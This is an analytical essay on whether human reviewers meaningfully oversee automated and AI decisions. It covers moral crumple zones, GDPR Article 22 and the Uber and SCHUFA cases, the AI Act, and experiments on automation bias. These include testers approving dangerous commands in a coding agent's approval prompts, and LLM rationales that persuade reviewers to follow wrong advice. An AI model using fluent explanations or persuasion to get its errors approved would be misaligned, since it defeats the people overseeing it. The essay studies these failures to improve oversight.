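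A reviewer can also absorb blame. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over, and so protects the technology's reputation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that supplied cooling water, but their control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading they relied on misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

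Rules can assign blame to the human operator in advance. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Two of its three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Elish notes that, under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take over. Under those standards, only the crew could have malfunctioned. Green reports a similar pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a man on a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

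In the invented world, the log of Tove's case might show a reviewer's name beside "upheld" but not that the reviewer had 30 seconds and no recall notice on her screen. The accidents Elish describes illustrate the pattern but can't show how common it is, and she gives a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known. Elish's argument depends on a mismatch between what people control and what others hold them responsible for. A reviewer with ten cases a day, the full file and real authority would deserve more of the blame.

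### Control without a veto on every case

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) agree with the sceptics that having a person in the loop is not enough for such control. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on affects the outcome without being in a position to judge it. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, adapted from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility.

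Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. The operator of the invented world suspends accounts to stop theft. An AI that suspends Tove for refunding faulty hats fails to track that reason, even if a human reviewer upholds the suspension. If engineers teach the AI to treat refunds after a recall notice as ordinary trade, it tracks the reason better, even if no reviewer looks at the case.

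The tracing condition requires that people can always trace an outcome to at least one person who helped design or operate the system and understands it well enough to answer for it. That person might be the manager who approved the fraud rule. A reviewer who upheld the suspension in 30 seconds, without the relevant facts, does not qualify. A veto on each case is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet either condition.

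Both conditions concern how people design and run the whole system, so a large number of cases doesn't by itself violate them. But the conditions are necessary, not sufficient, so someone can accept both and still require a third. Some scholars of autonomous weapons insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think that NATO's existing targeting procedures provide enough control. The demand for a decision on each attack is presumably persuasive in large part because the decisions concern killing. Few people would extend it to deleting messages about hats, though some might extend it to decisions that take away someone's livelihood.

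An operator could also satisfy the tracing condition in name only, by making one senior official answerable for all million rulings. Unless she understands the system and can change it, she is a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures she couldn't prevent. Veluwenkamp (2022) writes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that such accounts try to avoid a responsibility gap, a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Naming an official formally fills that gap but doesn't give her the control that would make blame fair.

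Tracking also concerns the reasons of the people who design and deploy the system, and Tove is not one of them. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that writing on human oversight usually centres on the professional who uses an AI system. Ji thinks the central question should include whether the person subject to a decision can understand, question and reshape it. An AI could follow its operator's considered reasons on almost every ruling and still leave Tove with nobody to write to if she wants to question one.

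### Reasons for a veto besides catching errors

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without settling what that person's job is. The job may be to correct errors, give reasons, protect the dignity of the people affected, carry liability, slow the process down, or stop it in an emergency. A reviewer who fails at one job may succeed at another, so a low catch rate alone doesn't prove a veto useless. Defenders of the veto still have to say which job the reviewer does, because the jobs need different conditions.

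Green sets out the argument that human oversight protects dignity, although he doubts that oversight policies achieve this. Algorithms apply fixed rules, and treating an individual justly sometimes requires a person to weigh circumstances that no rule foresaw. People also describe being assessed by algorithms as dehumanising. In the weapons debate, the Holy See has held that letting a machine control a human being's life and death is wrong in principle, however advanced the machine. An argument of that kind doesn't depend on how good the AI is or what share of its errors a reviewer catches.

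This defence does, however, require somebody to consider the individual. If the fifty reviewers in the hypothetical tried to open every ruling, one of them would click through Tove's case without considering it, and a message saying that a member of staff had reviewed it would be slightly deceptive. The defence would therefore be much stronger if reviewers had fewer cases. More authority would also help, since a reviewer who listens to Tove but cannot lift the suspension can do little more than be polite.

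Legitimacy is a weaker argument for a veto. Bainbridge expected people to remain involved in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk ones with no human component. If a veto leads residents to accept the AI's rulings, the operator benefits, but the residents benefit only if the veto works. Otherwise, it gives them the false reassurance that worries Green.

A high volume of decisions is less of an obstacle to halting a system, since a supervisor can switch off the fraud rule with a single decision. The supervisor needs a reliable alarm, the authority to act and a safe way to stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for plants where shutdown is simple and cheap. People could shut a plant down by hand if the process could wait several minutes while they worked out what was happening. Failures that unfold within seconds needed a reliable automatic response.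 If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

At Three Mile Island, the operators used their power to intervene to stop the emergency cooling. Similarly, someone with a switch for the fraud rule could turn it off because she mistook a real wave of theft for a malfunction. More authority would make that mistake easier, so using a power to halt well depends heavily on good information and practice.

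### Who has to prove that the veto works

Green wants government agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, and to assume that human oversight will fail unless evidence shows otherwise. He does not want to remove human oversight or ban all algorithms, but he would prohibit some uses, such as those that violate fundamental rights. For other uses, an agency would ask how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved, given the stakes.

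| | Algorithm not trustworthy | Algorithm trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Little need for discretion | People decide by default; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit | The algorithm decides alone or nearly so |
| Great need for discretion | People decide alone | People decide by default; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit |

Green adds that too much human involvement could make decisions worse where the algorithm decides nearly alone. Under his proposal, an agency that planned to combine people with an algorithm would have to test the combination, first in laboratory experiments with laypeople and then with the professionals who would use it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the agency's report. He models the proposal partly on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments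 to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

In the invented world, removing spam would probably fall to the AI. Suspending traders needs discretion, so people would decide by default. If 50,000 of the day's rulings are suspensions and each takes ten minutes, the operator needs about 1,040 people working eight-hour shifts, and if it won't pay for them, it has to suspend fewer accounts. One could object that this holds the AI to a stricter standard than the people who would otherwise decide, who may be slow or biased. Green notes that rejecting an algorithm doesn't mean leaving things as they are, but his procedure includes no equivalent test for the human process.

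His proposal does apply human judgement where there are few decisions to make, since a council considers each system only once. But approval in advance cannot lift Tove's suspension, and councillors can rubber-stamp a report just as reviewers rubber-stamp a ruling. A private online world also has no council unless its residents or a government create one.

The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers will sometimes fail and asks how institutions can plan for it. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he borrows from democratic theory because democracies build distrust of officials into their institutions. His principles call for overseers to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, hold limited powers, answer to courts and work transparently. In the invented world, this might mean that two reviewers must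 agree before a suspension stands, that reviewers rotate, and that Tove can appeal to someone the operator doesn't employ.

Requiring two reviewers to agree helps only if they make different mistakes, as with a second check on vetoes. It takes more staff time than that check because it covers every suspension, so the same staff can review half as many suspensions or spend half as long on each reading.

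## What the law counts as human intervention

Green wants agencies to prove that human oversight works before they rely on it. European data protection law already imposes a narrower burden. A company that presents a decision as a person's work may have to show a court that the person took a real part in it. The rule comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. The idea is older. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that France barred its courts in 1978 from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, and that an EU directive of 1995 extended the principle to automated decisions about individuals in general.

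### Article 22 clause by clause

Paragraph 1 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing", including profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan. Cancelling a contract or refusing a welfare benefit has a legal effect. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, and the GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

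Suppose the company behind the invented online world is based in the EU. Deleting a message about hats changes nobody's legal position and hardly affects anyone significantly, so Article 22 doesn't apply. Suspending Tove's account stops Tove from earning a living, which is much closer to the examples in the preamble. If 50,000 of the day's million rulings are suspensions, Article 22 covers those and perhaps some of the refund disputes. It doesn't prevent the operator from automating the rest.

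Lawyers have disagreed about whether paragraph 1 is a right that people must invoke or a ban that binds companies from the start. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that issued the main guidelines on the article in 2017, read it as a ban, as did the EU Court of Justice in 2023. The difference is large at high volume. If people had to invoke the right, the operator could automate all 50,000 suspensions and wait to see who objected. Under a ban, each suspension is unlawful unless an exception covers it.

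Under the exceptions in paragraph 2, a company may leave a decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under paragraph 4, the machine may use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

The contract exception depends on what "necessary" means. Under the Working Party's strict reading, automation isn't necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. But its guidelines also say that an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job may need fully automated means to draw up a shortlist. On that reasoning, a very large number of decisions can itself be a reason not to involve a person.

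Under paragraph 3, a company that relies on a contract or on consent must give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. When a law authorises the automated decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards. In Tove's case, the operator might argue that it needs automatic suspensions to perform its contract with traders. If that argument succeeds, the AI may suspend Tove without any person looking at the case, but Tove can then ask for human intervention.

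The operator could also have a reviewer make the decision, in which case Article 22 doesn't apply and Tove has no right under paragraph 3 to a further review. Real review is expensive because the suspensions alone would take about 1,040 people. A company that only claims to have reviewers saves their salaries and avoids the duties of Article 22, so it has a reason to exaggerate how much its reviewers do.

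### The kind of reviewer regulators ask for

The Working Party's guidelines require human oversight to be meaningful, not just a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies machine-made profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Under the guidelines, companies should also record how far people are involved in a decision, and at what stage, in the risk assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing.

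A similar standard applies to human intervention after a decision has been made. Whoever handles the request needs the authority and ability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person has sent in, which in Tove's case is the recall notice.

This covers much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, but the guidelines set no minimum time per case or maximum caseload. They arguably imply a limit, since nobody can consider all the relevant data about forty refunds in 30 seconds, but a regulator would have to argue this case by case.

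"Actual influence" is also hard to apply. A skilled reviewer of a very accurate AI may do best by approving 99.9% of its rulings, and her records would look almost the same as those of someone who approves everything without checking. The Working Party offered no test for distinguishing the two reviewers.

### Uber's risk team in Kraków

In a Dutch court case, Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers for alleged fraud, which cost them much of their income. Nobody from the company had spoken to them or heard their side. The drivers asked Uber for information about the personal data behind the decisions. Whether the decisions were solely automated mattered because the GDPR requires companies to disclose "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

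Uber argued that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that one or more members of a risk team in Kraków, Poland, then investigated each case by hand. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this account in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023. According to the summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the appeal court held that Uber had in no way shown that the team's work was much more than a purely symbolic act.

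The appeal judges wanted evidence of actual reviews, and Uber's description of its procedure was not enough. They had no examples or counts of cases in which the risk team contacted a driver after the first warning and temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent. A company whose staff do this should be able to produce some files.

It makes sense to look for a conversation in fraud cases because the driver may know something that the software doesn't, such as a closed road that explains a detour, just as Tove knows about the faulty hats. But a conversation is an imperfect sign of careful review, since a reviewer could reach the right answer from location data alone, or carelessly call every driver and change nothing. The court also considered procedure rather than the share of false fraud flags the team caught, which would show whether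 the team protected drivers.

The burden of proof mattered a lot here. The court needed to find only that Uber hadn't shown that the people in Kraków read their cases, not that they had clicked through them unread. This rule favours drivers, which is reasonable because the company holds the logs and the drivers can't see them. It also makes the judgment weaker evidence about what happened in Kraków than a quotation about "symbolic" review suggests.

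A human rights association also complained to regulators in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, France's data protection authority. The Dutch authority led the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, and in August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000. IO+'s news report *Uber fined €825M* (2026) states that the regulator found that, from 2018 to 2022, Uber's systems deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings with no person involved, and that Uber did not adequately tell drivers these decisions were automated.

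Uber disputes this. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and will appeal, according to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek report on the fine. The company also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers across Europe over low ratings in 2021.

If that figure is right, it weakens any excuse based on volume. One person spending an hour on each of the 126 cases would finish in about sixteen working days. The figure comes from Uber, covers a single year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show that reviewing everything would have been easy. But the decisions that take away people's livelihoods can be few enough for real review even when a company's software makes millions of other decisions. The drivers waited about six years from the complaint to the fine.

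The EU's newer Platform Work Directive deals with such cases more directly. Member states must write it into national law by December 2026. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Platforms must also provide enough staff for oversight, with the competence, training and authority to override the machine, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection addresses a problem found among the Polish job-centre advisers, whose managers discouraged changes. National regulators and courts will determine how many staff are enough, and so whether each case gets ten minutes of review or ten seconds.

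### When a score settles the matter

In the Uber case, the software and the person reviewing its output were within one company. Lenders often buy automated credit scores from another company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the score to banks. A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

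The EU Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank or other user "draws strongly" on the score when deciding. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for the reasoning, but the lender doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The agency does know, but it would not have to explain. Counting the score as a decision requires the agency to explain it.

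A decision can therefore still fall under Article 22 when a person at the end of the process can veto it. A bank clerk may have the formal power to lend to anyone, but if she refuses nearly everyone with a poor score, the score in substance determines the outcome. The Court relied here on a general pattern in how lenders behave, whereas the judges in the Uber case asked for examples of reviewers at work.

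The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. When lenders nearly always follow a score, they may be doing so unthinkingly, or because it predicts repayment better than their clerks do. If the score is better, telling clerks to depart from it more often would produce more bad loans and more unfair refusals. Applicants need an explanation just as much in either case, so the ruling makes sense as a rule about who must explain a decision, but it would be a poor measure of whether reviewers are paying attention.

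Explanations matter because people can't contest reasoning they don't know. In February 2025 the Court held, in another case about credit scoring, that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must put the claim before an authority or a court and cannot just refuse to answer. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied this ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. If Tove learned that the AI had counted forty refunds in one evening, she could point to the recall notice.

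### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. One change would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule that a decision may rest solely on automated processing, but only under the listed exceptions. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

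Rijo describes the proposal as an attempt to move away from reading Article 22 as a ban. On the wording alone this seems overstated, since allowing something only in listed cases still forbids it in all others. The clause about contracts looks more important. Under the Working Party's reading, an operator would struggle to call automation necessary if it could reasonably have a person decide on suspensions. The Commission's version would no longer count that option against the operator.

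Member states have gone back and forth on this in the Council, where their governments negotiate EU law. The first Council draft appeared to drop the change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that regards Article 22 as a key safeguard, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft of 21 May 2026, published as the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), returned to the article, restoring the phrase "right not to be subject" but keeping the Commission's point about contracts. Its preamble explains that a company may automate a decision even if a person could also take it, and that the company should choose the least intrusive of equally effective automated methods.

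| Text | Starting point | Is automation "necessary" for a contract if a person could have decided? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 in force | A right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions | Not if an effective, less intrusive method exists, in the Working Party's view |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Solely automated decisions allowed only under the exceptions | It can be |
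| First Council draft, early 2026 | As in force | As in force |
| Council draft, May 2026 | As in force | It can be |

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt failed. The Society for Computers and Law (SCL) doesn't mention Article 22 in its list of the main GDPR changes in that position. This doesn't show that member states abandoned the May wording, because a short summary can easily leave out one article of a 179-page text. The adopted document, numbered 14756/26, shows whether they did.

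None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has adopted its own position. According to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), Parliament had not done so by 25 October, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form, with the case law described above.

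Supporters of the change can cite the Commission's reason for it, legal certainty. A company that handles a million cases can't easily tell in advance whether a court will think people could have decided them. The change would also keep the rights in paragraph 3. But in contract cases, protection would depend less on whether a machine should decide alone and more on what happens when someone complains.

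### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom has already made that shift. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Companies may now make significant decisions by machine if they provide safeguards, and tighter restrictions apply only to decisions that use sensitive data.

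Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This is close to the idea in SCHUFA, because a person who signs off on a score counts for less the more the score determines the result. The Act lets ministers specify in regulations what is or isn't meaningful involvement.

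The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has for years given organisations advice similar to the Working Party's. It expects reviewers to weigh up a system's recommendation and consider other factors, not apply it routinely, and to have the authority and competence to go against it.

If British law applied in the invented world, the operator could suspend Tove by machine without showing that this was necessary for a contract. It would have to tell Tove about the decision, let Tove make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. As in the EU, these rules would not cover an operator with real reviewers. The British approach gives operators less reason to pretend that a human decided, since admitting that a machine did no longer makes an ordinary suspension presumptively unlawful. But residents who never complain lose the protection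 that a ban on automated decisions gives them in principle.

California has adopted a stricter definition of human involvement, in rules that apply from January 2027. A decision falls outside the rules on automated technology only if a person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who sees only the words "refund fraud, 40 transactions" would not meet this definition, even if she thought hard about them.

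### Designing for oversight under the AI Act

Data protection law concerns whether a person took part in a decision about someone, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns whether people can oversee the system. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that fit the risks and the system's degree of autonomy.

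The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, decide not to use it or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

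Article 14 is unusual in recognising a psychological reason why a veto might fail, but the findings on training that Green cites suggest that being aware of the bias won't remove it. The article also sets no minimum catch rate for overseers and no limit on how many cases one person may handle. A provider could build a clear screen with a working stop button and a warning about over-reliance, and a customer could still put one reviewer in charge of 960 rulings a shift. The customer might then be in breach of its own duty to give her the necessary support, but the law sets no numerical threshold that either of them could use to check.

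Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate may exempt police and border authorities. Two people may still confirm a wrong match if they both rely on the same blurred photograph.

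These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission suggested a delay of up to 16 months (CADE, *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*), and the Council gave the changes final approval on 29 June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then there can be no record of how regulators enforce Article 14 or what they accept as effective oversight.

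Even then, it might not help Tove. The list of high-risk uses includes software that scores people's creditworthiness but expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. An AI that suspends independent traders for suspicious refunds is probably not on the list either, unless the law treats those traders as the operator's workers. Article 22 would still apply to the suspension.

### Requests and rulings

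When an automated decision is lawful under the contract or consent exception, people get human intervention only if they ask for it. Complaints direct reviewers to people who believe something went wrong, but reviewers never read most decisions. Suppose, as before, that 5,000 of the invented world's 50,000 daily suspensions are wrong. If one in ten of the wrongly suspended traders asks for human review, and reviewers correct 60% of those cases, they lift 300 wrongful suspensions and leave 4,700 in place. Even reviewers who made no mistakes would lift only 500.

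Human intervention can correct errors only for people who ask for it, and they first have to know that a machine decided. According to the Dutch regulator, many Uber drivers did not know. Rijo notes that most people find out by requesting their own data under a different article of the GDPR. Each step takes effort, and someone who has just lost an income may put that effort into finding a new one instead.

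Court rulings have a similar limit as evidence. They can establish whether a company proved that its review was real, but only for the people who sued and on the files the company produced. The Amsterdam judgment does this for a few drivers and helps show what proof a court will expect. It can't show what share of companies' reviews are real, because the case wasn't chosen at random. Companies with conscientious reviewers may attract fewer lawsuits, which would make reviews look worse in the rulings than they are in ordinary practice. People harmed by a rubber-stamped decision may never learn that it wasn't properly reviewed, which would make reviews look better than they are.

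Regulators can go further than courts because they can demand a company's internal records without waiting for a driver to sue. To find out how often human reviewers actually decide, regulators would have to sample files at random, including from companies that nobody has complained about. The investigation of Uber, by contrast, began when an association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers who knew they had lost their accounts.

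## Experiments on whether reviewers catch an AI's mistakes

Regulators who open a company's files can see what its reviewers did, but often can't tell which decisions were wrong. Experimenters can, because they plant the errors themselves and count how many people catch. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some students also had a computer that watched the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always correct. Students with the computer did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events when the computer did not prompt them, and followed its recommendations even when their training and the instruments contradicted them.

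Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found automation bias in experts as well as beginners and in teams as well as individuals, and they concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They also found that people neglect to monitor a machine when other tasks compete for their attention. Many users of AI agents are in this situation, because they see approval prompts while working on something else.

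### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test of the approval prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

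Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Anthropic's classifier, an automated check that blocks risky actions, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. If the operator of the invented online world had enough reviewers to open all one million rulings, and they caught errors at the testers' rate, they would stop 1,360 of the 10,000 wrong rulings. They would do more good than harm only if they overturned fewer than about one in 730 of the right rulings.

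Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so it's unclear whether they would meet such a standard. Someone who rejected 13.6% of all prompts at random would get the same score. The testers probably did better than that, since Claude Code users reject only about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. The classifier's score has the same problem, because a program that blocked everything would score 100%. And since each tester saw only one dangerous command, the result could mean that everyone catches about one in seven, or that one tester in seven reads every prompt. In the second case, an operator could look for more such people.

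Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study to explain why it was making the classifier, rather than approval prompts, the default for most subscribers. The classifier targets irreversible and destructive actions, so a clearly dangerous command is close to what Anthropic built it to catch. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and may reasonably have thought that a destructive command in a vendor's test environment would do no real harm. Developers with their own files at risk might read more carefully, so 13.6% is weak evidence of their exact catch rate. But the 75-point gap is large enough that a substantial correction for these problems would not eliminate it.

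The testers also did worse later in a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But even early in a session, the testers did worse than the most exhausted reviewer in Turan's simulation, who catches 20%. At 30 seconds a case, a reviewer in the invented world would get through 50 cases in 25 minutes.

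The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that it let through (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). Having the testers review those 116 commands after the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### Doctors and a failing machine

Diagnosis is a doctor's main task, whereas approving commands distracted the testers from theirs. In November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a randomised study of whether doctors notice that a diagnostic AI has stopped working. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%)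 said without being asked that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

The fall in accuracy shows that the physicians relied on the machine, but they did not always follow it. In the last block the AI was wrong every time, so a physician could be right only by rejecting its advice. They did so in more than half of the cases, about four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. This comparison may overstate the physicians' skill, since someone guessing between two possible answers would be right half the time. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual display in that block, which made the evidence the physicians needed confusing.

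The reviewers seldom drew a conclusion about the machine itself. A reviewer in the invented world, for example, might reverse a dozen strange suspensions in an afternoon without thinking that the fraud rule had broken. This matters for the power to halt a running system, because a supervisor who waited for reviewers to report a malfunction might wait a long time, although a count of their reversals would reveal it.

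The study tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most real systems do. The paper presents its findings as initial evidence.

Knowing how AI goes wrong doesn't seem to protect doctors from its mistakes either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that ran from June to August 2025, physicians in Pakistan diagnosed written cases and could choose to consult an AI. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how language models work and how to spot their errors. Half received error-free suggestions on six cases, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six. The group given flawed advice scored about 73%, against about 85% for the other group.

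That comparison shows that doctors scored worse with bad advice than with good advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap came from bad advice lowering scores and how much from good advice raising them. The training may also have reduced the harm without removing it, but testing that would have required a group of untrained doctors.

### Explanations that persuade

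A reviewer who sees only "refund fraud, 40 transactions" has little to go on. But several experiments suggest that adding an explanation written by a language model can make her more likely to go along with the AI without making her better at catching its mistakes.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment using 48 real submissions to a competition for health projects. 72 of the competition's staff and judges and 156 students decided which submissions should go through to the next round. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each one. Each person worked in two of three conditions: without AI, with the recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a short written rationale. A timer allowed two and a half minutes per submission.

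People reached the same verdict as the AI 54% of the time when they couldn't see its verdict, 73% when they saw only its recommendation, and 75% when they also saw its rationale. Those averages hide a difference between rejections based on facts, such as whether the project had a prototype, and rejections based on judgement, such as whether its quality deserved a reader's time.

| AI's recommendation | Verdicts that matched it, without seeing the AI | With a bare recommendation | With a rationale |
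|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail, on a factual criterion | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Fail, on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Rationales added nothing where people could check the facts themselves. They had the most influence on questions of judgement, where people deciding on their own mostly disagreed with the AI. The effects were similar for staff, judges and students, so experience in the field didn't protect people.

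Agreeing with an AI is a mistake only if the AI is wrong, and there is no record of which health projects deserved another reading. The researchers also set the AI's threshold for passing a submission somewhat arbitrarily, to screen out more than half of them. People who worked alone passed 68%, which may have been too lenient. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), concludes that AI help improved screening with or without rationales, and that rationales brought no gain in quality over recommendations alone.

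A 2026 revision is more critical of rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the revision measures the verdicts against those of an independent expert panel. Bare recommendations improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not, because people followed more of the AI's rejections of ideas that the panel wanted to keep. The researchers say that the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", cases in which a person rightly rejects the AI's advice. The result for rationales has changed between versions, which is a reason not to rely on its exact size, but in no version did rationales produce better choices than bare recommendations.

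Other studies found a similar pattern with different tasks. In *Evaluating the False Trust* (2026), people who saw a language model's reasoning, or an explanation it wrote afterwards, accepted more of its answers, whether or not the answers were correct. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 online participants acted as hiring managers and saw the AI's reasoning in brief, at length or not at all. Seeing it made them trust the AI more and use less of what they alone knew. This would be a problem for Tove, whose case depends on a reviewer knowing that honest traders sometimes recall faulty hats.

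Letting reviewers question the AI may not solve this. The management scholar Hila Lifshitz, quoted by MIT Sloan, says that systems like GPT-4 respond with more persuasion when users challenge them. A reviewer who asks "are you sure?" could therefore get a longer argument for the suspension.

None of this counts against explaining decisions to the people they affect, who can compare the reason given with what happened. A reviewer doesn't know what happened, so she can mistake a fluent explanation for evidence.

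### When reviewers do correct the machine

Reviewers miss a computer's mistakes more often in some tasks than in others. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research in which experienced physicians examining mammograms failed to overrule a computer's wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases. That rate is worrying in cancer screening, though the physicians still overruled the wrong advice more than half the time. Doctors reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) did less well. Correct advice made them more accurate, but occasional wrong advice made them far less accurate than they were without help.

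*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) had people answer hard exam questions, and questions about long texts they had little time to read, with help from a chatbot they knew to be unreliable. These participants scored substantially higher than either the chatbot alone or people working without it. They could test the chatbot's knowledge by talking with it, and answering the questions was their only job.

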